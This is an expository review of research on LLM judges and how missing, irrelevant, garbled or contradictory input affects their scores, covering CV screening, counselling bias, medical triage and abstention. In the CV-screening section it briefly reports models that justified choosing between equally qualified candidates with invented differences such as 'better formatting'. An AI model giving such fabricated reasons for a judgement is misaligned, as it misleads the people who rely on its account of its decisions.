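Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, come closest to separating relevance from length. They asked models to find errors in text written by other AI systems, with and without the source the text was based on. In one case, a user had asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its sources did not give enough information. Without the sources, the judge made the same error in three separate runs, finding nothing wrong with the reply. When it also saw the sources, it found that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

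Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims, some supported by a source document and some not. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flagged and the share of supported claims it did not flag. Guessing would score 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing document.

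Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 types of error by whether a reader could recognise them from the text alone. Seeing the source raised the share of errors found by 21 percentage points on average when only the source could reveal them, but lowered it by 10 points when they were visible in the text itself. The drop came mainly from translations out of English, so the evidence that relevant material can hurt is quite narrow. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the English original drew the judge's attention to the meaning and away from other mistakes.

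The evidence that irrelevant material can worsen judgements is stronger. In another test, the judge saw no source, the correct source, or a source of similar length for a different question.

| Source shown | Errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 12.4 |
| Wrong source | 76% | 20.9 |
| Correct source | 92% | 7.5 |

When given the wrong source, the judge made many more complaints, and some happened to match real errors. Someone who counted only the errors found would have thought any extra document was useful.

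The judge did not need most of the correct source. Kumar and colleagues selected the three sentences closest in meaning to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. With these sentences alone, the judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the judge saw everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled. Placing the correct source among up to ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

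In these experiments, the reliability of the judgements depended almost entirely on whether the input included the relevant information. When it did, the input's length had little effect. An employer would therefore gain more by asking Ana for the dates of her jobs than for a longer CV.

Some of these figures depend on a second model, which decided whether a judge's complaint matched an error that people had marked. Under a stricter matching rule, judges with the source no longer found more errors than judges without it on one dataset, partly because judges without the source quoted so much of each answer that they got credit for nearly every error. The results for the 1,100 claims required no matching. Kumar and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions before running their experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the thresholds they had set.

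When models had to answer questions rather than judge answers, adding the first half of the evidence improved accuracy more than adding the rest. Llama-3.1-8B was right 32% of the time with no supporting material, 78% with half of it and 93% with all of it. Irrelevant material lowered its accuracy from 32% to 20%.

### What a model puts in the gap

When a fact is missing, a model may assume the typical case. In one of Wong and colleagues' examples, a 50-year-old man with acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, has had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. A simpler version of their system, which chose its questions without a systematic method, asked mostly about his heart, lungs and legs, never about vomiting or alcohol. It concluded that he had a heart problem, which is a natural first guess for chest pain, and ten questions did not correct it. Wong and colleagues picked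 this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is.

A model may also use its own idea of the right answer. Kumar and colleagues' judge rejected 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question but still had no source. The question may have prompted the judge to think of its own answer and reject anything different. The two prompts also had slightly different wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

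A model can also assume the best or the worst about missing information. GPT-4o assumed the worst when it criticised abstracts for leaving out details. Varshney and Ganuthula's suggestion that GPT assumed the best was about a shortened job description, not incomplete CVs. There is no good evidence that models generally assume the best about incomplete files, but an employer can't rely on a gap having no effect either.

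If a file is incomplete but mentions a person's background, the model can fill the gap with a stereotype. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz et al., 2026) tested this with short descriptions of fictional American school students. Six models played a school counsellor and used a four-point scale to answer questions about each student, such as whether the student should go to a good university or straight to work. Each description appeared with 14 different labels for race and gender, family income or immigrant background, and once with just "a student". The descriptions had nine levels of detail. The shortest contained only the label and the situation, while the fullest also gave grades, attendance and teachers' opinions. The models gave 243,000 answers in total.

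When planning for life after graduation, the models given only an income label rated low-income students 0.59 points below an unlabelled student and affluent students 0.39 points above. The gap was almost a full point on a scale from 1 to 4, although the descriptions contained nothing about either student's abilities.

Concrete facts reduced these differences. The table shows the average size of a label's effect in either direction.

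| Type of label | Label only | With average grades and attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Family income | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Race and gender | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The remaining effects may be partly due to chance, because an average that ignores the direction of each difference can't cancel out random variation.

A judge that fills gaps in the evidence with a group's average would produce this pattern. In the earlier model of merit, suppose the judge's estimate of the average is 10 points higher for one group than for another. If two candidates, one from each group, had identical evidence, the judge would score them 8 points apart with one item about each and 2 points apart with sixteen.

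More text did not reduce the effect of a label unless it contained relevant facts. In college counselling, models given only the label rated Asian girls 0.36 points above an unlabelled student. When a few sentences about the student's time at school were added, but no grades or attendance, the difference was 0.46. When the added text was vague and negative, nearly all the labelled groups scored higher than an unlabelled student with the same description. Gemini Flash rated them 0.52 points higher on average. The models may have been overcorrecting for prejudice, but Adamczyk and colleagues did not test the cause.

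GPT-5.2 showed little bias at any level of detail, so a lack of information doesn't have to lead to stereotyping. DeepSeek Reasoner, however, still rated labelled students 0.29 points higher on average when it had ordinary grades and attendance figures. Facts reversed the bias on one question, which asked whether a student's problems came from lack of effort or from outside causes. The models blamed immigrant students 0.25 points more than unlabelled ones when given a vague but positive description, but 0.30 points less when given average grades and attendance.

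Rerunning the models would not have exposed most of these stereotypes. Adamczyk and colleagues ran DeepSeek Chat five times on all the questions that used the least detailed descriptions. The scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.89, which usually indicates good reliability. But those descriptions contained no facts about any individual, so the stable differences could only have come from the questions, the situations, the wording and the labels. The questions ranged from discipline to advanced courses, which made a high correlation easier to reach. Adamczyk and colleagues did not repeat this test with fuller descriptions, so they can't say whether more evidence would have made the model more consistent.

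### Names and detail in CVs

Employers would want to know whether a name influences a model more when the rest of the CV contains little information. Recent studies of CV screening have varied names and qualifications, but not in a way that answers this question.

Roy and colleagues varied both. They found no overall difference in scores between names, although differences appeared for some combinations of model and job. Their results also suggest that some omissions from a CV matter more than others. In 39 of 56 combinations of model and job, the effect on the score depended on which required qualifications a candidate had.

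*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) compared four versions of each CV, with the same work history but different cues to the applicant's identity, such as name and title. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gave models pairs of equally qualified candidates and let them decline to choose. When the CVs contained clues to race or gender, most models still picked a candidate in more than 10% of cases. Some justified the choice with invented differences, such as better formatting. Neither study tested whether these effects grew as CVs became less detailed.

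The available evidence about length is only correlational. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), CVs differed in length because they listed different languages, activities and hobbies. Length had almost no correlation with how often a candidate won a direct comparison (−0.02 on average), and longer CVs scored very slightly lower (a correlation of −0.11). The differences in length were small and came from details that would rarely decide an application.

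In an older study, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) reported that document length and the frequency of a name both affected which CVs were selected. However, they tested embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. Models that read a CV and write a score may behave differently.

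No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated the effect of CV length on a language model's scores, or measured how much repeated scores vary as facts are removed from a CV. A test would need to change length and content separately. Researchers could lengthen one version of each CV with sentences that add no facts, and in another version replace dates and duties with neutral text of the same length. They could then score every version repeatedly under several names, using a new chat each time, to see whether missing facts make scores vary more, make names matter more, or both.

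## When the input is long enough but poor

A file can contain every fact the criteria call for and still be hard to use. Suppose Ana's CV now lists her licence and all her dates, but in two columns. The employer's software reads straight across the page, so her job titles run into dates from other jobs. Bad wording, spelling mistakes, irrelevant text and contradictions can cause similar trouble. Several researchers have changed the text around the facts while keeping the facts fixed. Some of the resulting changes in judgement were noise, while others were bias because they went mainly in one direction.

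### One candidate, five CVs

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, built fictional candidates from O*NET, a US database of the skills and tasks that occupations require. For each of 17 occupations, they created two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates. They then presented each of the 102 candidates in five ways:

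- an original CV with bullet points;
- a wordier version that repeated the same facts;
- a version in paragraphs;
- a version in polished, AI-style prose;
- a version with the damage that software can cause when it extracts text from a document, such as lines in the wrong order.

Before scoring, an automatic check rejected any version that had lost a required fact, gained an unsupported skill or revealed the candidate's level. It passed 505 of the 510 CVs.

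Chen and Xiao had six small open models score each CV separately against the occupation's requirements, then compared the scores in pairs. They measured validity by how often the stronger candidate got the higher score. The flip rate is how often a pair's result changed when both CVs switched from the original presentation to another one. The last row shows BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula.

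| Judge | Validity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| BM25 | 48.8% | 4.0% |

The two Llama models were about equally stable, although one ranked candidates much better than the other. Mistral had the second-highest validity but also the second-highest flip rate. BM25 almost never changed its ranking when CVs were rewritten, because the rewrites kept most of the key phrases, but it put the stronger candidate first less than half the time.

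Validity and stability can differ because a judge can repeat its mistakes, and because a flip can correct a mistake as well as cause one. If a judge ranked a pair correctly with probability v under each presentation, and its errors under different presentations were independent, its flip rate would be 2v(1 − v), which is 49% for both Gemma and Llama-3.2. Gemma's actual rate was close to this, so a new presentation was almost like a fresh attempt. Llama-3.2's rate was only 28.5%, which suggests that it made many of the same mistakes each time. The comparison is rough because it ignores tied scores.

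Changing the prompt format also lowered Gemma's validity without raising its flip rate. The table shows its results with the conversational prompt format it learned in training. With plain text, its validity was only 28.7%, and its flip rate was also lower, at 36.3%.

The flip rates probably overstate how often a clear decision was reversed. A change from a tie to a small lead counts as a flip, and up to a fifth of the pairs were candidates of the same level, for whom neither order is correct. Chen and Xiao don't report a flip rate for reruns on the same input, so some of the flips may be random variation between runs.

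In another respect, the measure understates the effect of presentation. Both CVs in a pair always had the same presentation, so a style that added five points to every score would have caused no flips. Real applicants choose their own styles, so those five points could decide who gets an interview.

Chen and Xiao broke down Qwen2.5-7B's flips by type of change. Text garbled by extraction changed the most results (47.2%), followed by polished prose (40.4%), paragraphs (38.0%) and extra wording (25.2%). However, Qwen was not clearly better than keyword matching at ranking candidates, so the order could differ for a more capable model.

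Layout also affected larger models in a small test by researchers at the policy research organisation RAND. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) gave four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, texts with altered spacing, blank lines or indentation. On two of the three sets of texts, the judges' average accuracy was lowest on one of these layout tests and higher on paraphrases. Scores from 1 to 6 for student essays were less robust than yes-or-no verdicts on harmful content.

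Each test used only ten texts, so a single text could change a judge's result by 10 percentage points. Dev and colleagues also counted any score that differed from the expected one as wrong, so some failures may be ordinary marking errors unrelated to layout.

### Spelling mistakes and neutral verdicts

Spelling mistakes can make model judges less likely to return a neutral verdict. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four models judge 3,822 short passages that answered loaded questions about two named people. In one case, one of two employees working a double shift was exhausted by noon, and the question was who lacked stamina. Each model had to decide whether the passage supported the first person, the second or neither. Ryu and colleagues then damaged the passages' spelling and punctuation by fixed rules that left the content words in place, and had the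 models judge them again.

The first three columns of figures show the flip rate at a mild level of damage, where about 30% of words with three or more letters contained a typing error. "All three" means typing errors, informal spelling and missing punctuation together. The last two columns count the changes to and from a neutral verdict when typing errors were the only damage.

| Judge | Missing punctuation | Typing errors | All three | Neutral to a side | A side to neutral |
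|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 30 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 112 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3% | 10.7% | 12.3% | 240 | 2 |

Flip rates with all three kinds of damage ranged from about 2% for the most robust judge to about 12% for the least robust. The three open models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling cannot explain their flips. GPT-5.4's flip rate was nearly the same for each type of damage, so some of its flips may be retest noise.

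When typing errors changed Llama's verdicts, the change was almost always away from neutral. Llama had called about 2,114 of the undamaged passages neutral, and the errors changed 11% of those verdicts, but they changed only 0.1% of its other verdicts to neutral. As a result, the share of passages that it judged to favour one person rose from 44.7% to 50.9%. A researcher who used Llama to measure bias in misspelled forum posts would get too high a figure, and collecting more such posts would not correct it. For GPT-5.4, changes to and from neutral nearly cancelled out.

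Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must understand the whole passage to reach a neutral verdict, but can favour one person on the basis of a single readable fragment. Their results fit this explanation but don't establish it. They acknowledge that a judge might just match a misspelled name to one of the options. They also did not check whether the original verdicts were correct, or ask people whether the damaged passages still had the same meaning. They use "bias" in their title for any move from neutral to one side, whether or not the new verdict matched a stereotype.

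The earlier model of merit showed that missing facts can produce a middling score, but these damaged passages led the weaker judges to take a side. An employer therefore can't assume that a judge will score an unreadable CV cautiously.

### Longer papers get higher scores

*MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models as reviewers of 240 research papers from 17 fields. The models tended to give longer papers higher scores, whether they received the text or images of the pages. At several lengths, this pattern did not match human reviewers' judgements.

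This is bias, not noise, because a long paper keeps its advantage on every run. A stable bonus for length can make a judge look more reliable. In the earlier warehouse example, stable differences between candidates had a variance of 60 and noise had a variance of 12, so reliability was 0.83. Suppose the variance of 60 came entirely from differences in merit, and the judge adds a bonus for length that is unrelated to merit and has a variance of 40. Reliability rises to 100 ÷ 112, or 0.89, while the correlation between scores and merit falls from 0.91 to 0.73.

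Gao and colleagues did not lengthen any papers themselves, so part of the pattern may reflect what longer papers contain, such as additional experiments. Lin's exam answers show how misleading a correlation with length can be. Longer answers to the same question usually scored higher, with a typical correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 depending on the judge, because they covered more of the required points. A wordier style added almost no marks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote answers more than twice as long as those of GPT-5.6 Luna, but the two averaged 87.5% and 86.8% of the marks.

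Lin's judges had a detailed marking standard, which may have protected them from length bias. A paper's overall quality is harder to check point by point, so a judge has more opportunity to treat length as a sign of quality. Yang and colleagues padded answers with a stock passage that added no content, so their test is better evidence of a true length bias.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the list of references at the end of a paper distracted the model. DeepSeek-V3 picked the paper with the better conference result in 66% of pairs without the list and 57% with it. But removing the list also moved its scores for soundness and presentation slightly further from those of human reviewers. The test used only 96 pairs, and 32 questions for each quality scored, so both differences could be due to chance.

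### Harmless filler and harmful contradictions

Irrelevant text could interfere with a judgement even if the judge has no preference for length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested this by inserting unrelated text between the facts of a problem and the question. When 1,000 multiple-choice problems were extended to 30,000 tokens each, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the facts and question word for word in 970 cases, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%.

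Du and colleagues found that performance also dropped when the filler was blank space, and when they hid the filler from the model but kept the same distance between the facts and the question. They concluded that length alone harms performance. Larger commercial models were more robust. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 percentage points on school mathematics and at most about 3 on the other tasks.

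In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes this conclusion for tasks where a model only has to look something up. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked five models with up to 3 billion parameters for the code. With neutral filler, four of them stayed between 97% and 100% accurate. One of those four did so at lengths up to 32,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when Liu filled the same space with sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code.

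The likely mechanism is attention, the process by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, and the share that goes to the needed fact is

share = e^s ÷ (e^s + sum of e^t over all other tokens)

where s is the fact's relevance score and t is another token's score. Suppose the fact counts as a single token with a score of 10. A thousand filler tokens with scores of 0 would leave it with 96% of the attention, but one rival that also scored 10 would cut its share to 50%. In Liu's trials with texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the measured share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the correct answer lost probability, depending on the model. Length explained only 2% to 8%. Liu did not manipulate attention directly, so this is a correlation.

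Liu's experiment also casts doubt on two of Du and colleagues' conditions. When Liu hid the neutral filler from one model at 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 46 percentage points, although the same filler did no harm when the model could see it. Hidden text leaves gaps that don't occur in training, so the loss may come from the gaps rather than length. Blank space isn't neutral either, since it lowered the same model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 59.1% to 36.0% at 4,096 tokens, while ordinary filler lowered it only to 57.5%.

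These objections don't apply to Du and colleagues' tests with ordinary prose. Mistral-7B solved 70.6% of school mathematics problems with no filler and 35.5% with about 26,000 tokens of essays inserted. It solved 66.7% when it first copied out the relevant facts and then worked only from that copy. Filler seems to do more harm when a model has to reason with facts than when it only has to find one. Weighing a candidate against several requirements is closer to reasoning, but a CV is usually far shorter than 26,000 tokens, so the finding matters more for long patient records or legal files.

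Contradictions can make models less accurate even when the file is short. In Liu's texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models were 97% to 100% accurate when no other sentence gave the river a code, and 25% to 52% accurate when at least one did. Nothing in the text marked 4821 as the river's true code, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess, and the lower accuracy isn't evidence that the models read badly.

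A contradictory file is incomplete because it lacks the fact that would settle the contradiction. If Ana's CV says she started her night-shift job in 2019 on one page and in 2021 on the next, she may or may not have the five years that the employer requires. A judge could accept either date, and its choice could vary between runs, as it could if the date were missing. Deleting one of the dates would remove the contradiction, but the employer would still not know when she started.

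### Horse racing with 5 to 40 items of information

Neither Du and colleagues nor Liu measured how consistently a model repeats a judgement as the input grows, but an older study did this with people. Slovic (1973) described the experiment in a talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, and Big Al (2020) reproduced the passage in *Study of Horse Handicappers*. The participants were eight expert racing handicappers, who predict the order in which horses will finish. Each expert saw a list of 88 variables about horses' past performances and chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 they would most want to use. They then ranked horses with each amount of information and judged races a second time.

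On average, the experts were as accurate with five variables as with 10, 20 or 40. With more information, three became less accurate, two improved, and three stayed about the same. Slovic measured inconsistency by how often an expert changed the predicted winner, how many of the five ranks changed, and how far the horses moved in the ranking. All three measures were higher when the experts had more information.

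This result contradicts the claim that noise falls steadily as input grows, at least for these experts. But each expert had first picked the five most useful variables, so the added variables were ones they considered less important. The study doesn't show what would have happened if one of those five had been missing.

The earlier model of merit can accommodate both effects. With n items of evidence, the judge that samples its guesses has a retest variance of 400 ÷ (n + 4), which shrinks as n grows. Suppose the judge also weighs each item slightly differently on every run, which adds a variance of 1 per item. The total is then

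retest variance = 400 ÷ (n + 4) + n

| | 1 item | 5 items | 16 items | 40 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from guessing | 80 | 44 | 20 | 9 |
| Variance from uneven weighing | 1 | 5 | 16 | 40 |
| Retest standard deviation (points) | 9.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Noise falls until the judge has sixteen items and then rises, and at forty items it is about as high as at five. If each item added a variance of 4 instead of 1, noise would be lowest at six items. The handicappers' results would fit a judge that already had more items than the number that minimizes noise.

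The figure for uneven weighing is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for language models. A model that weighs evidence the same way on every run might never reach a point where more relevant facts add noise. In Van Buuren's experiment, answers became steadily less varied as more of the passage was restored, but each addition could contain the answer. The wordier CVs in Chen and Xiao's study added text but no facts, and still changed a quarter of Qwen's results. Neither experiment supports using a file's length to predict how steady its score will be.

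All eight handicappers became more confident as they received more information, although their accuracy did not improve on average and their rankings became less consistent.

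## Whether a model can tell that it has too little information

A language model that grew more confident with every added fact, as the racing experts did, would reach a conclusion too early when a long file lacked the deciding fact, and hold back when a short file already settled the matter. The ability to tell whether the deciding fact is missing also affects noise, because a model that detects the gap can decline to score instead of guessing.

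### When missing facts cannot change the answer

Doctors use the CHADS₂ score to estimate stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older each add one point, and a previous stroke or mini-stroke adds two. A total of two or more means high risk.

If some of these five facts are missing, the total has a lowest possible value, S_min, in which none of the unknown items adds points, and a highest possible value, S_max, in which all of them do. With a threshold of θ, the case is determinable if

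S_min ≥ θ or S_max < θ

An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, which is enough to make the risk high whatever the other three facts are. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are missing, could have anywhere from 1 to 4 points. The second patient's risk cannot be determined, even though their file contains more facts than the 80-year-old's.

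One fact can be enough, since a previous stroke alone adds 2 points, but sometimes even four facts are not enough. If the patient with high blood pressure turns out to be 68, the total is still either 1 or 3, depending on whether they have had a stroke. The next table covers every possible combination of known facts and their values.

| Known facts | Possible combinations | Share that are determinable |
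|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 40 | 35% |
| 3 | 80 | 58% |
| 4 | 80 | 79% |
| 5 | 32 | 100% |

The shares give every combination equal weight, although some would be more common than others among real patients. They show that the number of known facts is a poor guide to any particular case, but that a judge relying on it would often be right. An ordinary test might therefore not reveal that the judge was relying on it.

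### Choosing between two incomplete cases

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, designed a test of whether a model can tell that it has too little information for a decision. They used 15 medical scoring systems, including CHADS₂, to write 120 pairs of short patient descriptions. In each pair, one description gave enough information for a decision and the other did not, but both had similar lengths and the same number of missing facts. The prompt named the scoring system, asked which case had enough information, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. It did not list the scored items or the threshold, so the model had to recall them.

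Each pair appeared in nine conditions, for a total of 1,080 questions per model and setting. One condition left the pair unchanged. Two added a relevant fact, such as the age of 68 in the example above, to one case or the other. This fact never changed whether the case was determinable. The other six added irrelevant text, such as a family history of arthritis, to one case or the other. This text was either about as long as the relevant fact or long enough to make the case roughly two or four times its original length.

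If extra facts draw a model towards a case, they should cause errors when they are in the undeterminable case and prevent errors when they are in the determinable one. Watanabe and colleagues call the difference attraction:

attraction = error rate with the addition in the undeterminable case − error rate with the addition in the determinable case

A positive value means the addition made a case look more complete, and a negative value means less complete. If an addition only made the question harder, errors would rise equally on both sides and attraction would be zero. The table gives attraction in percentage points. "With reasoning" refers to the highest setting tested, and the irrelevant text is the short version.

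| Model | Reasoning | Error, unchanged pairs | Attraction, relevant fact | Attraction, irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Without | 34.2% | +29 | −21 |
| | With | 1.7% | +3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Without | 42.5% | +17 | −17 |
| | With | 12.5% | +19 | −1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Without | 34.2% | +27 | −36 |
| | With | 10.0% | +19 | −10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Without | 37.5% | +8 | −34 |
| | With | 16.7% | +13 | +3 |
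| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Without | 37.5% | +14 | −19 |
| | With | 20.0% | +18 | −4 |

Without reasoning, the models were not much better than a coin toss, which would be wrong 50% of the time. Reasoning helped all five models. But including a relevant fact in the undeterminable case raised every model's error rate, with or without reasoning. For Opus 4.5 with reasoning, the error rate rose from 12.5% to 23.3%, which means it got 13 more of the 120 pairs wrong.

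Irrelevant text had the opposite effect on models that did not reason. When it made the determinable case about four times as long, Qwen3.5-9B chose the wrong case 80% of the time without reasoning and 23% of the time with it. Reasoning therefore removed most of the effect of irrelevant text, but four of the five models were still clearly drawn towards relevant facts. Watanabe and colleagues call this factor coverage bias and conclude that it is separate from any effect of length. Filtering irrelevant text out of a file would therefore not correct it.

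GPT-5.5 may be an exception. At its highest reasoning setting, it was wrong on two of the 120 unchanged pairs and on six when the undeterminable case gained a fact. With so few errors, the attraction of 3 points could be due to chance. Its attraction was 29 points without reasoning and 8 at the lowest reasoning setting, so the bias may be a weakness of particular models rather than of language models in general.

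Because the test forces a choice, it measures whether models can tell the cases apart, not whether they would point out that information is missing. Comparing two cases side by side may also exaggerate superficial differences, and nobody has yet looked for the bias in judgements of single cases. Watanabe and colleagues asked each question only once, so they cannot say how many of the errors would recur if they asked again.

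### One case at a time

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, tested single cases. Eight models had to decide whether a patient met a criterion, did not meet it, or whether the answer was "Unable to determine". Each model was tested only on scoring systems it had already explained correctly, so its errors should not come from ignorance of the rules. One prompt asked only for the verdict, another added an instruction to think step by step, and a third also warned of dire consequences for mistakes and told the model to choose "Unable to determine" if it was unsure.

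The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the eight models.

| Prompt | Complete cases | Incomplete but determinable | Undeterminable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 98% | 88% | 45% |
| Step by step | 99% | 90% | 56% |
| Step by step, with warning | 99% | 86% | 65% |

With the plainest prompt, the models gave a definite verdict in more than half of the cases where no verdict was justified. A doctor classified the 125 wrong answers given with the step-by-step prompt and found that in 82% of them, the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing fact. Typically, it treated a condition as absent if the description did not mention it, and a model that always does this adds no variation to its answers when it is retested.

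Watanabe and colleagues argue that prompts change how often models abstain, but not how well they recognise when they should. Across models and prompts, better results on undeterminable cases tended to go with worse results on determinable ones (a correlation of −0.45). For example, the warning raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on undeterminable cases from 73% to 86% but lowered it on determinable ones from 81% to 62%.

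Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, because with the warning its accuracy on undeterminable cases rose from 50% to 67% and it still got every determinable case right. On average, the warning raised models' accuracy by 9 percentage points on undeterminable cases and lowered it by 4 on determinable ones, so it seems to have done more than make the models cautious. But each model's figures come from only about 20 to 30 cases of each type, so the individual differences are uncertain.

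### Emergency triage as facts arrive

In an emergency department, a nurse questions the patient and then assigns an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' judgements improve during such a conversation. Six models judged the urgency of 425 patients' cases from complete records. They also judged urgency at five points in each simulated conversation based on patient records. The first was after four turns, which covered the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming).

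The table shows agreement with the correct level, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. This version of Cohen's kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two levels.

| Model | Complete record | First four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
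| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

No model clearly benefited from the rest of the conversation, and the two Qwen models did significantly worse with it. Turning on reasoning did not generally improve results.

Srirag and colleagues attribute this to anchoring: the models choose a level when they read the chief complaint and keep it as more facts arrive. Their evidence is that deleting the first four turns lowered agreement at the first point by 0.03 to 0.21, while deleting later turns made almost no difference.

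Two of their other results suggest that anchoring is only part of the explanation. By the end of the conversation, deleting the opening lowered agreement by only 0.01 to 0.09, so the models depended little on it by then. The later turns also changed the models' judgements for the worse, with all four open models giving the correct level a lower probability as the conversation went on. For Qwen-3.5-27B, the typical probability fell from about 8% to about 2%.

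In a further test, the models could assign a level at each of five points in a conversation or wait for more of it. GPT-5.5 had decided by the second point in 55% of conversations. Three clinicians who read 50 of the same conversations usually waited longer. Their levels agreed with the correct ones at a kappa of 0.89 to 0.94, compared with 0.30 for the best model. The clinicians were co-authors of the study, but they did not see the correct levels.

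The clinicians' results show that the conversations contained enough information. The models judged no better with the whole conversation than with the first four turns, so waiting would not have closed their gap with the clinicians. The models needed to use the facts better as well as recognise when they had too few.

### How often models decline to answer

Outside tests with a fixed scoring rule, models often answer when they should not. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from medical exam questions and told five models that they could abstain. The models still picked a wrong option about 70% of the time on average. A prompt that encouraged caution lowered this to 48%. Grok 3 improved the most, but it also answered fewer questions correctly when the correct option was still available. The other four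 models lost about one percentage point of accuracy on those questions.

*When Confidence Fails* (2026) similarly reports that even the best models tested chose "insufficient information" in fewer than 40% of cases. In both experiments, however, the researchers removed an answer rather than facts about the patient, so they tested whether a model would reject a list of bad options, not whether it would notice a gap in the evidence.

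Handler and colleagues came closer to that with open questions that doctors had judged to need more context. When nothing in the question suggested danger, other language models judged that between 73% and 96% of a model's answers committed too early. Grok 3, for example, answered a vague description of hand tremors with a detailed list of possible diagnoses and interim advice. When the question showed signs of an emergency, the rate was only 5% to 36%. The models could hold back, but signs of danger seemed to prompt them to do so much more than missing context did.

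In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) deleted key facts from medical questions and measured a model's uncertainty by the number of answers it could not rule out. Deleting the facts raised uncertainty less than adding an option to abstain did. An extra option can increase that number by itself, which may explain part of the difference. But in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) found that leading models rarely abstained even when the question was hidden and the options included "I abstain".

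*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches. The share of cases in which a model recognised that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% when the patient's history was complete to 13.8% when it was 20% complete.

Legal advice shows the same pattern. *LexPilot* (2026) tested three models on questions about Chinese civil cases that lacked essential facts. The models told the user about the gap only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time, and predicted the verdict outright 34.4% to 41.3% of the time.

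### Lack of ability or lack of a prompt

Models may be unable to tell whether missing facts matter, or they may be able to tell but answer anyway because neither the prompt nor their training encourages them to stop.

The best evidence that models notice missing information without mentioning it in their answers comes from *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026). Li and Gu gave small Qwen3 models questions with a missing premise, such as one that asked for the cost of a 36-minute phone call but omitted the rate for the first 16 minutes. The 4-billion-parameter model often pointed out such gaps in its written reasoning, but in 42.7% of those cases it still gave an unsupported answer. A two-sentence instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain raised its success on unanswerable questions from 47.0% to 74.8%, while its accuracy on answerable ones barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.3%.

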